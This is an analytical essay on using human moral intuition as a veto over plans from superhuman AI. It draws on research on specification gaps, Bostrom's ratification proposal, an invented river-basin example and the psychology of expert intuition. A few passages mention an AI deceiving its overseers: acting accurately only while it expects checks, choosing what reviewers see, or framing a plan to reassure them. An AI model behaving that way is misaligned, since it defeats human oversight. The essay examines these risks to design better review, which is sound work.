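# Human moral intuition as a check on plans made by superhuman AI

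## What an intuitive check on an AI's plan is

An intuitive check is a stage of review in which people can stop an AI system's plan because it seems wrong to them, even if it breaks no written rule. It is meant to catch harmful plans that written safety rules allow. The check matters most when the AI plans better than its reviewers. AI systems already write mathematical proofs that people had failed to find, but a computer can check a proof line by line. No comparable test exists for a proposal to change how a region farms, builds or uses its water.

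A *superhuman plan* is a plan that no person could have produced and whose reasons no person can fully follow. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain the appeal of such plans in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. An objective that rewards results lets a designer ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find it, but the same freedom creates the danger. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. An agent that acted at random would rarely get a change accepted, so doing serious damage would take skill. A reviewer therefore cannot treat evident competence as a sign of safety.

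### Moral intuition

A *moral intuition* is a quick judgement, made without conscious reasoning, that something is right or wrong. In *The New Synthesis in Moral Psychology*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2007) contrasts it with moral reasoning, a slower, conscious process that uses information about people and their actions to reach a verdict. He argues that people usually reason after having an intuition, to find support for a verdict they already hold.

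An intuitive judgement can also take a long time to form. In *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan points out that a person may have to study a complicated case at length before reaching a judgement, much as they might study an intricate work of art before knowing whether they like it. The judgement is still intuitive if the person does not infer it from other beliefs. A reviewer could therefore spend a week studying an AI's plan and end with an intuition about it.

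People often cannot say what their intuitions are based on. *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care about Them?* (Allman and Woodward, 2008) retells a case of Haidt's in which an adult brother and sister have consensual sex with no possibility of pregnancy. Most people immediately judge this to be wrong. When an interviewer asks why, they mention birth defects, and when reminded that there can be none, they say it just seems wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. A review procedure that accepted only reasoned objections would discard all such judgements, including any that were correct.

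Some unexplained judgements are correct, at least outside morality. Allman and Woodward describe two nurses caring for a premature baby. The novice noticed that the baby was lethargic and that her temperature had dropped, but saw no danger. The temperature was still in the normal range, so a written limit on temperature would not have raised an alarm either. Her experienced colleague thought the baby "just looked funny", noticed mottled skin and a rounded belly, and told the doctor that the baby was in serious trouble. The baby was developing sepsis, which would probably have killed her without immediate treatment.

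Other unexplained judgements are noise. Haidt and Thalia Wheatley hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word. They then had them read about Dan, a student council president who picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. When the text contained the word, a third of the subjects said that Dan had done something wrong, and a few invented reasons, such as that he was a snob seeking popularity. Nobody in the comparison group condemned him. The nurse's alarm and the disgust at Dan may well feel the same to the person who has them.

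In a 1974 passage that McMahan quotes, Peter Singer argued that we should set aside our particular moral judgements, on the assumption that they probably derive from discarded religions, warped views of sex and customs that once helped groups to survive. McMahan replies that no moral theory is nearly as well established as a well-tested scientific theory, so a compelling intuition need not give way to a moral theory. The designer of a review procedure can leave much of this dispute to philosophers, because a veto is informative if reviewers object to harmful plans more often than to good ones, wherever their intuitions came from, and this can be measured.

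### Formal constraints and what they leave out

A *formal constraint* is a limit on the AI's plans, written precisely enough for a program to check whether a proposed plan meets it. *VASO* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots and drones, contains typical examples. The ground robot must stop at the next step whenever it observes a person, and its speed must always stay below 0.5. The drone's altitude must always stay below 10.

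Limits on a plan's consequences are harder to write. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) says such a limit needs three parts: a safety specification that states what must not happen, a world model that predicts the effects of an action, and a verifier that proves the plan safe relative to that model or puts an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Forbidding harm to people this way requires formal definitions of harm and causation. The paper concedes that neither is easy to give in general, though theoretical proposals exist. The guarantee also covers only the effects that the world model includes.

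*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, identifies "specification completeness" as the main difficulty, because it is hard to anticipate every kind of unsafe action in an open-ended setting. Economists recognise the same problem in contracts, which cannot settle in advance what should happen in every circumstance. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) draws on this comparison and shows why a gap in the specification becomes harmful once a capable system optimises around it.

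In their model, people care about L features of the world, but the AI's objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so more of one feature means less of another. As long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, the AI can improve its objective by giving up a little of that feature to gain a little of an included one. The process can therefore settle only when every omitted feature is at its minimum. In their example, a content recommender's objective includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. The total value to its designers rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

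The theorem concerns objectives. A constraint works differently, by setting a minimum for one feature. But constraints protect only the features that someone thought to list, and an AI can still sacrifice the others for gains elsewhere.

A complete list of what people value would not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that values every feature people value and is wrong only about how much of one to give up for another. A restaurant's AI might care about both meals served and customer satisfaction, and still sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve the most meals. Under the model's assumptions, an objective of this kind exists whenever people would rate at least one efficient outcome as terrible, where "efficient" means that no feature can improve without another getting worse. The paper does not show that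 training is likely to produce such an objective.

McMahan has a related suspicion from moral philosophy, which he says he cannot prove. He thinks that if rational people with no prior moral ideas drew up a moral code, it would miss much of what nearly all societies treat as morality. His examples are the difference between killing and letting die, the difference between intended and merely foreseen harm, and duties to people outside one's own society. People respond to these distinctions without having written them down.

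Written constraints can fail to cover some harms, so there is a case for adding an *intuitive veto*, the power to stop a plan because it seems wrong, without having to show which rule it breaks. A *reviewer* is a person who sees a proposed plan and may veto it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes specification, which defines how a system should behave, from validation, which checks whether the specification meets the needs of users and society. Constraints are part of specification, and the veto is part of validation. It makes sense to apply the constraints first, so that reviewers see only plans that satisfy all of them. Any remaining harm then comes from something the constraints failed to cover.

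A veto is one possible response to these results. Marklund and colleagues argue for another, limiting the AI's capabilities, and Cross and colleagues favour designs that optimise less hard. Either measure should reduce the number of harmful plans that reach reviewers, but both also give up some of the benefit of a superhuman plan.

### Bostrom's ratification proposal

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether people should review an AI's plans before the AI acts on them, a step he calls ratification. In his example, the plans belong to a "sovereign", an AI that acts in the world on its own, in this case to carry out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Before launching the sovereign, its builders make an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and ask it what the sovereign would do.

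The oracle gives its forecast along with tools for exploring it. It could provide pictures of the future, biographies of randomly chosen people, and statistics on how many sentient beings will live at different times and how well they will fare, including the worst off. It could also point out things the operator had not thought to ask about but would consider important.

Such a preview could expose an error in the sovereign's design while there is still time to scrap it. Bostrom also warns that knowing the outcome in advance may change what people will accept. Rival factions might submit to an impartial procedure while each is confident of vindication, but a preview could show them beforehand which of them loses. A sponsor who saw every sacrifice that the morally best future requires might lose the resolve to proceed. And people who could send back any draft they disliked might end up with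 a future that fits their present ideas too closely. Bostrom concludes that using a preview is prudent on balance, but he would give the reviewer only a simple veto, with no power to adjust the details. The reviewer could use it only a few times before the whole project ends. This role is much like the Last Judge that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004.

Bostrom's reviewer judges an entire future. An intuitive check uses the same arrangement repeatedly, for individual plans. It also assumes, as Bostrom openly does for the sake of his example, that the oracle works as intended.

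*Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, contains an objection to previews. The future is very large compared with a human brain or a short conversation, so the AI has to summarise it and direct the reviewer's attention to the details that would make it unacceptable. An AI that is wrong about people's values, and does not know how it is wrong, cannot know which details those are. On this view, a preview helps only when the AI recognises that some feature might bother people but is unsure whether it would. The objection is strong when the AI alone chooses what to show, but weaker for Bostrom's randomly chosen biographies, because nobody has to know in advance which lives will matter.

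### The river plan

In an invented example, an AI proposes 3,000 coordinated changes to dams, crops and water prices over 40 years in a river basin of 20 million people. The plan ends floods and raises harvests, but from year 25 salt reaches the groundwater, and 2 million people lose their drinking water. Nobody tells the reviewers about the salt. The AI may not have hidden it; its objective may have covered floods and harvests but not drinking water.

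A limit on salt in groundwater would have stopped the plan, but in a real case nobody knows beforehand which limit is missing. A preview might also have stopped it. If the basin's population stays the same, one inhabitant in ten ends up without drinking water. Ten biographies picked at random from the plan's last year would then have a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, of including at least one such person. With 22 biographies, the probability is about 90 per cent. Both figures assume that the oracle's model of the basin includes the movement of salt.

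The river plan is harder to check by intuition because it is unprecedented, its effects come late, and its reasoning is opaque. Nobody has watched a basin go through 3,000 coordinated changes, so no reviewer has learned from earlier cases to recognize the first signs of trouble, as the experienced nurse had. Novelty is a problem for constraints too. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and doubt that people can build accurate enough models of economies or sensitive ecosystems by hand.

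Because the harm is delayed, the plan would look like a success for 24 years. A reviewer who pictured the first two decades would find nothing to object to, and one who approved the plan would learn of the mistake too late to improve any verdicts on similar plans reviewed in the meantime.

The reasoning behind the plan is hard to follow because the purpose of each change depends on how it combines with the others. Three thousand changes form about 4.5 million pairs, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each pair would need about 36 working years. Any explanation that a person can read must leave out nearly all of these combinations. This opacity does less harm when reviewers can see the outcome, since they can object to salt in the wells without understanding how it got there.

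The organisers of an intuitive check first sort the questions a plan raises into those a written rule can settle, those a trial can settle, and those only a person can judge. They then test whether the reviewers' experience applies to the plan and whether the reviewers' verdicts depend on the harm itself or only on how it is described. Next, they measure how often reviewers stop harmful plans and how often reviewers stop good ones. They need both figures to set the threshold, which is how strong a reviewer's unease must be to stop a plan. After that, they can decide how to present the plan so that its distant consequences are visible, and how to guard against plans that win approval by looking good. Before the first plan arrives, they also need to decide how to handle a veto.

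## Sorting what a rule, a trial or only a person can check

The case for a plan rests on many claims, and few need a reviewer's intuition. A program can check a reservoir's water level against a limit, and a field trial can show whether a new crop grows, but only people can judge whether a rise in water prices is fair. Organisers can sort the claims in four steps.

1. Write out the claims one by one, so that each could be false on its own. Add the claims that the proposal leaves out. To find them, the organisers go through what the inhabitants depend on, such as drinking water, and add, for each item, the claim that the plan leaves it no worse.
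2. Ask of each claim whether a program could check it against a precise statement. If so, run the check and note what it takes for granted, such as a model of the river. Each assumption is a new claim to sort.
3. Ask of the remaining claims whether a trial could test them. The result has to arrive before the plan becomes hard to undo, and the trial itself has to be reversible. The AI's record on earlier predictions can replace a trial if those predictions concerned the same kind of event and looked equally far ahead.
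4. Give reviewers whatever is left, and separate predictions about what will happen from judgements about whether it would be acceptable.

The separation in step 4 matters because people may also be unable to settle a claim that no program or trial can settle. Reviewers have some standing to judge whether a sacrifice is acceptable, but they can't use moral intuition to work out how salt moves through an aquifer. When an important prediction remains untested, organisers usually do better to change the plan, for instance by delaying its irreversible parts, than to ask reviewers how they feel about it.

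Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), sorts research in a similar way. In some fields a single number measures progress. In ordinary science, people can use experiments and formal methods to evaluate work that no single number captures. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people can only think and argue. A 40-year plan contains a good deal of futurism, so part of it falls in this group. Carlsmith rates the human record in conceptual research as fairly weak, because disagreements are widespread and persistent.

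### Claims a program can check

Some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses factoring as an example. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

Computers can now check very long mathematical arguments too. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979, as Root.cz reported in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that each formula has more than six billion terms when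 written out in full for a 13 × 13 grid. Mathematicians have long had a shortcut for the determinant. The proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

Anthropic's proof takes up about 70 pages, plus about 73,000 lines in Lean, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a program can check every logical step. Anthropic's Lean version passed three independently built checkers, so someone who cannot follow the argument can still know that its steps hold. OpenAI also supplied a Lean version.

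Even here, a person still has to check that the code captures everything the paper claims, because, as NDTV points out, Lean's check of the coded statement does not by itself establish this. Mathematicians can compare the code with definitions of VP and VNP that they have shared for decades, but no comparable definition exists for "this does no serious harm".

Even a flawless proof that a plan is harmless would leave this gap open. A comment under John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) imagines an AI that offers a proof that a certain fridge best serves a buyer's long-term values. The buyer could not verify the proof, because people do not understand their values well enough to tell whether its assumptions about them are correct. In the river basin, a proof might define serious harm as death or injury, and the plan could then pass despite the salt.

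The claim is also very broad. One victim would refute it, but establishing it means checking every inhabitant, every year and every way the plan might hurt someone.

Researchers who need a test for harm sometimes assume one. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) study how an AI agent should repair damage it has done to a computer system. In their formal treatment, an "external oracle" labels every state of the computer harmful or safe. This is reasonable because they want to study repair separately from detection, but the organisers of a review have no such oracle.

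A narrower check can also pass when the outcome is disastrous. In an example from the same paper, an agent downloads what looks like a routine update from a software vendor's official server, but attackers have taken over the server and signed a malicious update with a stolen certificate. A program that checked the signature would presumably accept it. Every step looks safe to the agent, yet the computer joins a network of hijacked machines that the attackers use against other targets.

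### Claims a trial or a track record can test

Weather forecasters rely on AI predictions whose reasoning they cannot fully follow. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are, on average, as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models, and that the center ranks the model among its best tools. Forecasters have good reason to trust these predictions because they can check each one against the storm within days.

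The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). Up to 6 September of the 2026 season, the model predicted the paths of storms better than the official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent five days ahead, but it predicted their strength only as well. Forecasters who knew only its results for paths would have expected its strength forecasts to be better than they were.

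The same caution applies to long-range predictions. In the 25 years before salt reaches the basin's groundwater, the river plan's organisers could score more than 1,800 consecutive five-day forecasts, but they would have no score on the salt. An excellent record of predicting next week's river levels is weak evidence that a prediction about the aquifer in year 25 is right, because the slow processes that carry salt hardly affect next week's levels.

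Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A track record is evidence about the process. It helps people judge a new plan only if the AI performs as well on questions they cannot score as it did on those they could. Carlsmith also warns that an AI with hidden aims could distort this evidence, for example by predicting accurately while it expects people to check.

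Trials have a different weakness, their small size. Organisers can try new crops in one valley, but they have only one basin, and an effect that depends on all 3,000 changes will not appear in a trial of 50. Economists have a similar difficulty. Carlsmith notes that they often cannot run controlled experiments and must use existing data.

### Claims left to people

Judgement is a poor measure when reviewers disagree. Li and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of plans for repairing harm done by computer agents. Two people independently judged 130 of the 1,130 pairs. Cohen's kappa for their agreement was 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The raters also tended to favour quick, narrowly targeted repairs, even when these were less thorough or did less for the long term.

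The raters had to choose between two ways of cleaning up, and both may often have been decent, so we can't infer from the low figure that people would disagree as much about a catastrophe. A preference for quick fixes is more worrying in a review of a 40-year plan, since it could lead reviewers to favour proposals whose harms come late.

Another comment under Wentworth's essay distinguishes outputs that a reviewer finds hard to judge from outputs that a reviewer confidently approves after overlooking something. A reviewer who notices the difficulty can ask for an explanation or refuse. Confident mistakes are more dangerous because the reviewer sees no reason to use a veto, and an AI that searches for plans people like will make such mistakes more common.

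### The dispute over checking and making

AI researchers disagree about how much people can check. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people cannot tell from inspecting a powerful AI's output whether its consequences will be good. The AI considers options that people would never examine, and its actions affect a world that people only partly understand. A plan that people could not have made depends on something the AI knows and they do not, so they cannot work out all its results from their own knowledge. He argues that people could fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that domain. An AI might also choose what it shows people in order to deceive them.

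Yudkowsky compares the reviewers to people in the thirteenth century who see a correct design for an air conditioner. They would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics that they do not know. They could still build the machine and feel cold air within minutes of turning it on. But that trial would not reveal every consequence. Manufacturers had sold certain refrigerants for more than 40 years before chemists worked out, in 1974, that these chemicals damage the ozone layer.

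The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says it does not fit practical experience in research and development, where checking is much easier than making in virtually every domain, but he does not argue this at length. He also accepts that people usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails, and that some of the highest-level questions about AI will have to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning instead. The same applies to questions about a basin in year 25.

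Wentworth thinks people struggle to check even their own purchases. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, such as a keyboard or a fridge, he would usually find flaws he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers do not know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. One reader objected that a purchase can be worthwhile even when a better product is possible, and that civilisation depends on people relying on work they could not do themselves. This is a good defence of buying fridges, but it is weaker for a plan whose hidden flaw could leave millions of people without water.

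Checking a piece of work can be easier than producing it and still be too hard. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Reading the proof was surely less work than devising it, yet mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. In the discussion of his essay, Wentworth argues that a single property can be enough to block delegation if people need that property to survive and cannot easily verify it. For example, reviewers might confirm every claim a plan makes about dams and harvests and still miss a problem with salt.

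Christiano's side reasonably answers part of this by arguing that reviewers do not have to find every flaw unaided, because a flaw is often easy to confirm once somebody points it out. Organisers can therefore ask other experts or AI systems to look for objections, and can send back a plan that is needlessly hard to check. But if nobody raises an objection, the plan may still have flaws, so the reviewers have to judge how good the search was.

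### Move 37 and the AlphaZero study

Two episodes from board games show where each view holds. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its move 37 completely surprised Lee and the commentators, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues recall in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and AlphaGo won that game.

When AlphaGo made the move, experts inspected it and could not foresee its consequences, which is the situation Yudkowsky describes. A reviewer with an intuitive veto might well have stopped it, which would have been a false alarm. The rest of the game supports Christiano, since it ended within hours in a result that nobody disputed.

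Even so, a win is evidence about a whole game and does not prove that any one move was good. In a similar example from the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, and the product fails. The worker who made a backup connector may never find out whether that part was to blame. If the basin did well or badly after 3,000 changes, its managers would find it just as hard to tell which changes were responsible.

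The second episode was an experiment, published in *PNAS* in 2025, in which Schut and colleagues tested whether chess grandmasters could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They searched the program's internal activity for concepts, meaning units of useful knowledge. For each concept, they looked for a pattern that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it had considered and rejected. They used only positions in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves.

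They then filtered the candidates for teachability and novelty. A concept counted as teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on examples of it, got better at choosing the full program's move in new positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The novelty test compared patterns in AlphaZero's games with patterns in human games and removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both tests. Many of the others were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people know.

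Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve positions based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and then tried new positions. They got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one example, AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the side of the board away from the fighting, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Most players would capture with the rook on the side where the fighting is.

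The improvement gives Christiano some support, because experts learned to use ideas they had not found themselves. The study compared four players with their own earlier results, so it shows that such learning is possible but not how common it is. The grandmasters also had an easier task than a reviewer has. AlphaZero supplied the right answers and the researchers chose the examples, so the players did not face Wentworth's problem of knowing what to look for. Nobody asked them to reject an attractive plan with a hidden flaw. Schut and colleagues note that the truth is much easier to establish in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

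### Five claims from the river plan

A plan with thousands of parts contains some claims that suit Christiano's view and some that suit Yudkowsky's. The table sorts five of the claims from the river plan. The organisers had to add the claim about drinking water themselves.

| Claim | How to check it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| No scheduled release takes a reservoir above its limit | A program runs the 40-year schedule through the basin model | Whether the model matches the river |
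| The new crops raise harvests | Farmers grow old and new crops side by side for several seasons | Soil, pests and weather in later decades |
| The plan ends floods | Organisers score the AI's river-level forecasts every week | Rare floods and changes over decades |
| Drinking water stays safe for 40 years | No program or trial can settle it in time | Whether to accept the risk |
| The new water prices are fair to poor farmers | Reviewers judge | Disagreement among reviewers |

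A three-year trial without a serious flood would prove little about the flood claim. If the basin used to have a serious flood in one year out of ten, on average, the chance of three years without one would be 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, even if the plan did nothing. The table uses river levels because they give the organisers 52 weekly scores a year, but accurate forecasts do not guarantee that the dams can hold back an exceptional flood.

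More data alone cannot settle the price claim. A survey can establish how much poor farmers would pay and how many would have to sell their land. But whether it is right to ask this of them to keep towns downstream dry is a moral question, and reviewers can reasonably give weight to an intuition about it.

The drinking-water claim is the most dangerous one to leave to reviewers, because it is a prediction and their intuition is little help in judging it. A five-year trial would end 20 years before the salt arrived. The organisers can still require the basin model to track salt and have a program compare the result with a limit. They can also place sensors between the irrigated fields and the wells, which might detect rising salt years before it reaches anyone's tap. They can postpone any change that they could not reverse in that time. Reviewers would then only have to judge whether the inhabitants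 should bear the risk that the model is wrong and the sensors detect the salt too late.

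## Judging whether reviewers' experience applies to the plan

When reviewers decide whether farmers should pay more for water, or whether the basin's residents should bear a risk to their drinking water, they draw on their own experience and what others have taught them. This background may have little relevance to a basin that an AI has redesigned. Before the organisers give weight to a reviewer's intuition, they need to know where it came from and whether the plan resembles the cases that formed it.

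### Two conditions for skilled intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out to describe their disagreement about professional intuition and found that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually think of a single course of action, imagine carrying it out, and go ahead if they see no problem. Kahneman had studied errors, including his own. When he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt certain he could tell how each would perform. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as certain about individual candidates afterwards.

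Both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back stored information, and that information supplies the answer. Skilled intuition therefore requires an environment regular enough for cues to predict outcomes reliably, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Unlike burning buildings and sick babies, long-term politics does not meet the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political events for years and found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task, because history on that scale is too complex to forecast. A 40-year plan contains forecasts of this kind, for example that governments in year 30 will still pay to maintain the dams.

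Simple formulas often do better than people when cues are weak, because they use the same cues in the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. But people need similar cases to build a formula, and the organisers have only one basin.

The second condition is hard to meet when harm comes late. A nurse who suspects an infection soon learns from a blood test whether she was right. But if a harm takes 25 years to appear, someone who starts reviewing plans at 30 won't see the first result until 55, and by retirement at 65 will have seen results for only the first ten years of verdicts.

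Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, call a learning environment kind when the information people learn from closely matches the information they later have to judge, and wicked when it does not. Kahneman and Klein repeat an extreme case from Hogarth's earlier work, in which an early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

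A veto creates a milder version of this trap. If the organisers drop every plan that reviewers stop, the reviewers never find out which of those plans would have turned out well. They could become steadily more cautious without seeing any evidence that they are too cautious.

Experts can also be skilled at some parts of their work and poor at others. In a 1992 review, James Shanteau found that soil judges, grain inspectors and livestock judges performed well, while court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Organisers might well prefer the second group for a panel, since its members are used to weighty decisions. Auditors appeared on both lists. They do well with hard figures such as unpaid invoices, but may do much worse with signs of fraud. The organisers should therefore match reviewers' experience to each feature of a plan rather than certify a reviewer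 once for everything.

A reviewer's confidence is little help in judging whether their experience applies to a plan. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, whatever its quality, and the documents for a superhuman plan will probably be very consistent. Experts are better at noticing when a case fits no pattern they know, as good doctors do before deliberately searching for a diagnosis. That is a useful warning in medicine, but reviewers of superhuman plans could get it for every plan, good or bad, because these plans will often fit no known pattern.

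### Greene's argument about unfamiliar problems

The psychologist Joshua Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, makes a related argument about morality. It runs as follows:

1. People reach moral judgements through fast, automatic emotional responses and through slow, conscious reasoning. Greene compares these to a camera's automatic settings and its manual mode.
2. Automatic responses work well only if trial and error has shaped them. The experience may be our ancestors', as with an inborn fear of snakes. It may be our culture's, as with a fear of guns in people whom no gun has ever hurt. Or it may be our own, as when a child touches a hot stove.
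3. An unfamiliar problem is one "with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience".
4. It would be a miracle if our instincts were reliable about such problems. We should therefore rely less on automatic emotional responses there and more on conscious reasoning. Greene calls this the No Cognitive Miracles Principle.
5. A problem is probably unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do without disagreeing about the non-moral facts.

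Greene then uses the principle to support consequentialism, the view that only consequences ultimately make an action right or wrong. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. In his studies, Greene traces the refusal to an automatic response that depends partly on whether the killer uses muscular force. He thinks we should distrust the refusal because the case is unfamiliar.

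The river plan has both of Greene's signs. It depends on recent technology, and farmers and townspeople could agree on every figure in it and still disagree about the prices. According to Freiman's *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, Greene advised readers in a 2013 book to trust intuition in local, everyday matters and to reason critically about unfamiliar or controversial ones, especially large institutional problems. On its own, this advice would leave an intuitive veto over a plan for a whole river basin with little value, but three replies to Greene show why it does not settle the matter.

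In *Neurons and normativity* (2020), the philosopher Michael Dale doubts that anyone can sort problems into familiar and unfamiliar. Greene treats learning to drive as unfamiliar, but a new driver has ridden in cars since childhood and already knows how to judge distances and read signs. If culture can teach people to fear guns, it can also teach them a good deal about cars. Every decision mixes old responses with fresh thought, and nobody has found a threshold at which the mixture becomes unfamiliar. Brain scans do not supply one, because Dale finds that only one of the six regions Greene's studies assign to emotional judgement serves emotion alone.

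Familiarity also differs between people. Climate change is new to our species, but the daughter of climate scientists may have thought about it all her life. Greene could tell people to judge for themselves how familiar a problem is, but Dale replies that people are poor at observing their own minds. He concludes that philosophers should abandon the concept of familiarity.

Dale's criticism is a good reason not to dismiss reviewers' feelings about a plan by labelling the whole plan unfamiliar. It is a weaker objection to a review that considers one feature and one group of reviewers at a time. The organisers can ask which comparable cases a reviewer has handled and test the reviewer on cases with known outcomes, without asking how familiar the feature feels.

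Micah Lott's *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?* (2016) argues against drawing conclusions about moral theory from psychology. Perhaps we can explain why it is wrong to push the man. Warren Quinn, for example, argued that someone who harms a person as a means treats that person as material for a plan the person does not share, and that this is especially wrong among free and equal people. If Quinn is right, it doesn't matter that the refusal to push began as an automatic response. If we can find no justification, we already have grounds for doubt without brain science. Lott does allow that science can expose influences that people themselves consider irrelevant, such as the use of muscular force.

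Lott is persuasive about moral theory, but an intuitive veto exists partly for objections that reviewers cannot justify. The organisers can weigh a reviewer's reasons, as Lott recommends, but if the reviewer can only say that something seems wrong, they have only that person's experience and record to weigh. The origin of an intuition therefore matters most when the reviewer cannot justify it. A justification can sometimes be found later. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could not at first explain how they detected infections in premature babies. When researchers questioned them about particular incidents, they identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature.

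The philosopher Stephen Butterfill makes a third point in his lecture notes *Cognitive Miracles*, which is that fast judgement sometimes works in situations that seem unfamiliar. Evolution did not prepare anyone for chess, yet experts rely on fast judgement to play it. People who have never seen a cartoon can follow the movement in one, because the fast processes that track moving objects follow general principles that still apply to drawings. In the accompanying slides, Butterfill therefore narrows Greene's claim. It would be a miracle if fast processes were reliable in every kind of unfamiliar case, but not if they were reliable in one kind.

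A reviewer's intuition may be right about something the reviewer has never encountered, but it can also be misled. Cartoon artists, for example, choose images that viewers' fast mental processes will read as movement, although nothing on the screen moves. An AI that had learned what reassures its reviewers could similarly present a plan in a way that reassures them, whether or not the plan is sound.

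Butterfill recommends a rule from Hogarth, which says that people should trust an intuition if their past experience was representative of the present situation and came with plenty of valid feedback, and should otherwise be careful. Applying the rule does not require knowing how the intuition works.

### Railton's defence of learned intuition

The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 2014 that critics such as Greene make moral intuition look cruder than it is. Greene retells Railton's main example in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017). A lawyer defending a client against a murder charge has very strong evidence, but she increasingly feels that she is losing the jury. She gives up her usual detached style, speaks from conviction and wins. She could not have explained the feeling when it began, but it drew on long experience and made her break a habit, which a simple reflex would not have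 done.

Railton also defends the people who condemn the brother and sister in Haidt's story without being able to say why. The story ends well for the siblings, but he compares what they did to playing Russian roulette with their relationship. A reviewer who dislikes a plan that the AI predicts will end well may likewise be responding to a risk that the prediction leaves out.

Greene agrees that people learn their intuitions and that this learning can be sophisticated. But he replies that the learning needs cases representative of those the person will later judge, and feedback that rewards what we actually value. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone to fish in the Mediterranean, but not to ice fish in Manitoba. He also distinguishes flexibility in learning from flexibility in use, because an intuition formed over years of varied experience can still fail to adjust at the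 moment of decision.

He illustrates this with rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Experimenters then feed it until it wants no more and put it back, and under some conditions it keeps pressing. The rat has come to value the action itself, regardless of what it produces. Psychologists call this model-free learning. In model-based learning, an animal learns what leads to what, such as the layout of a maze, and can change its route when someone moves the cheese.

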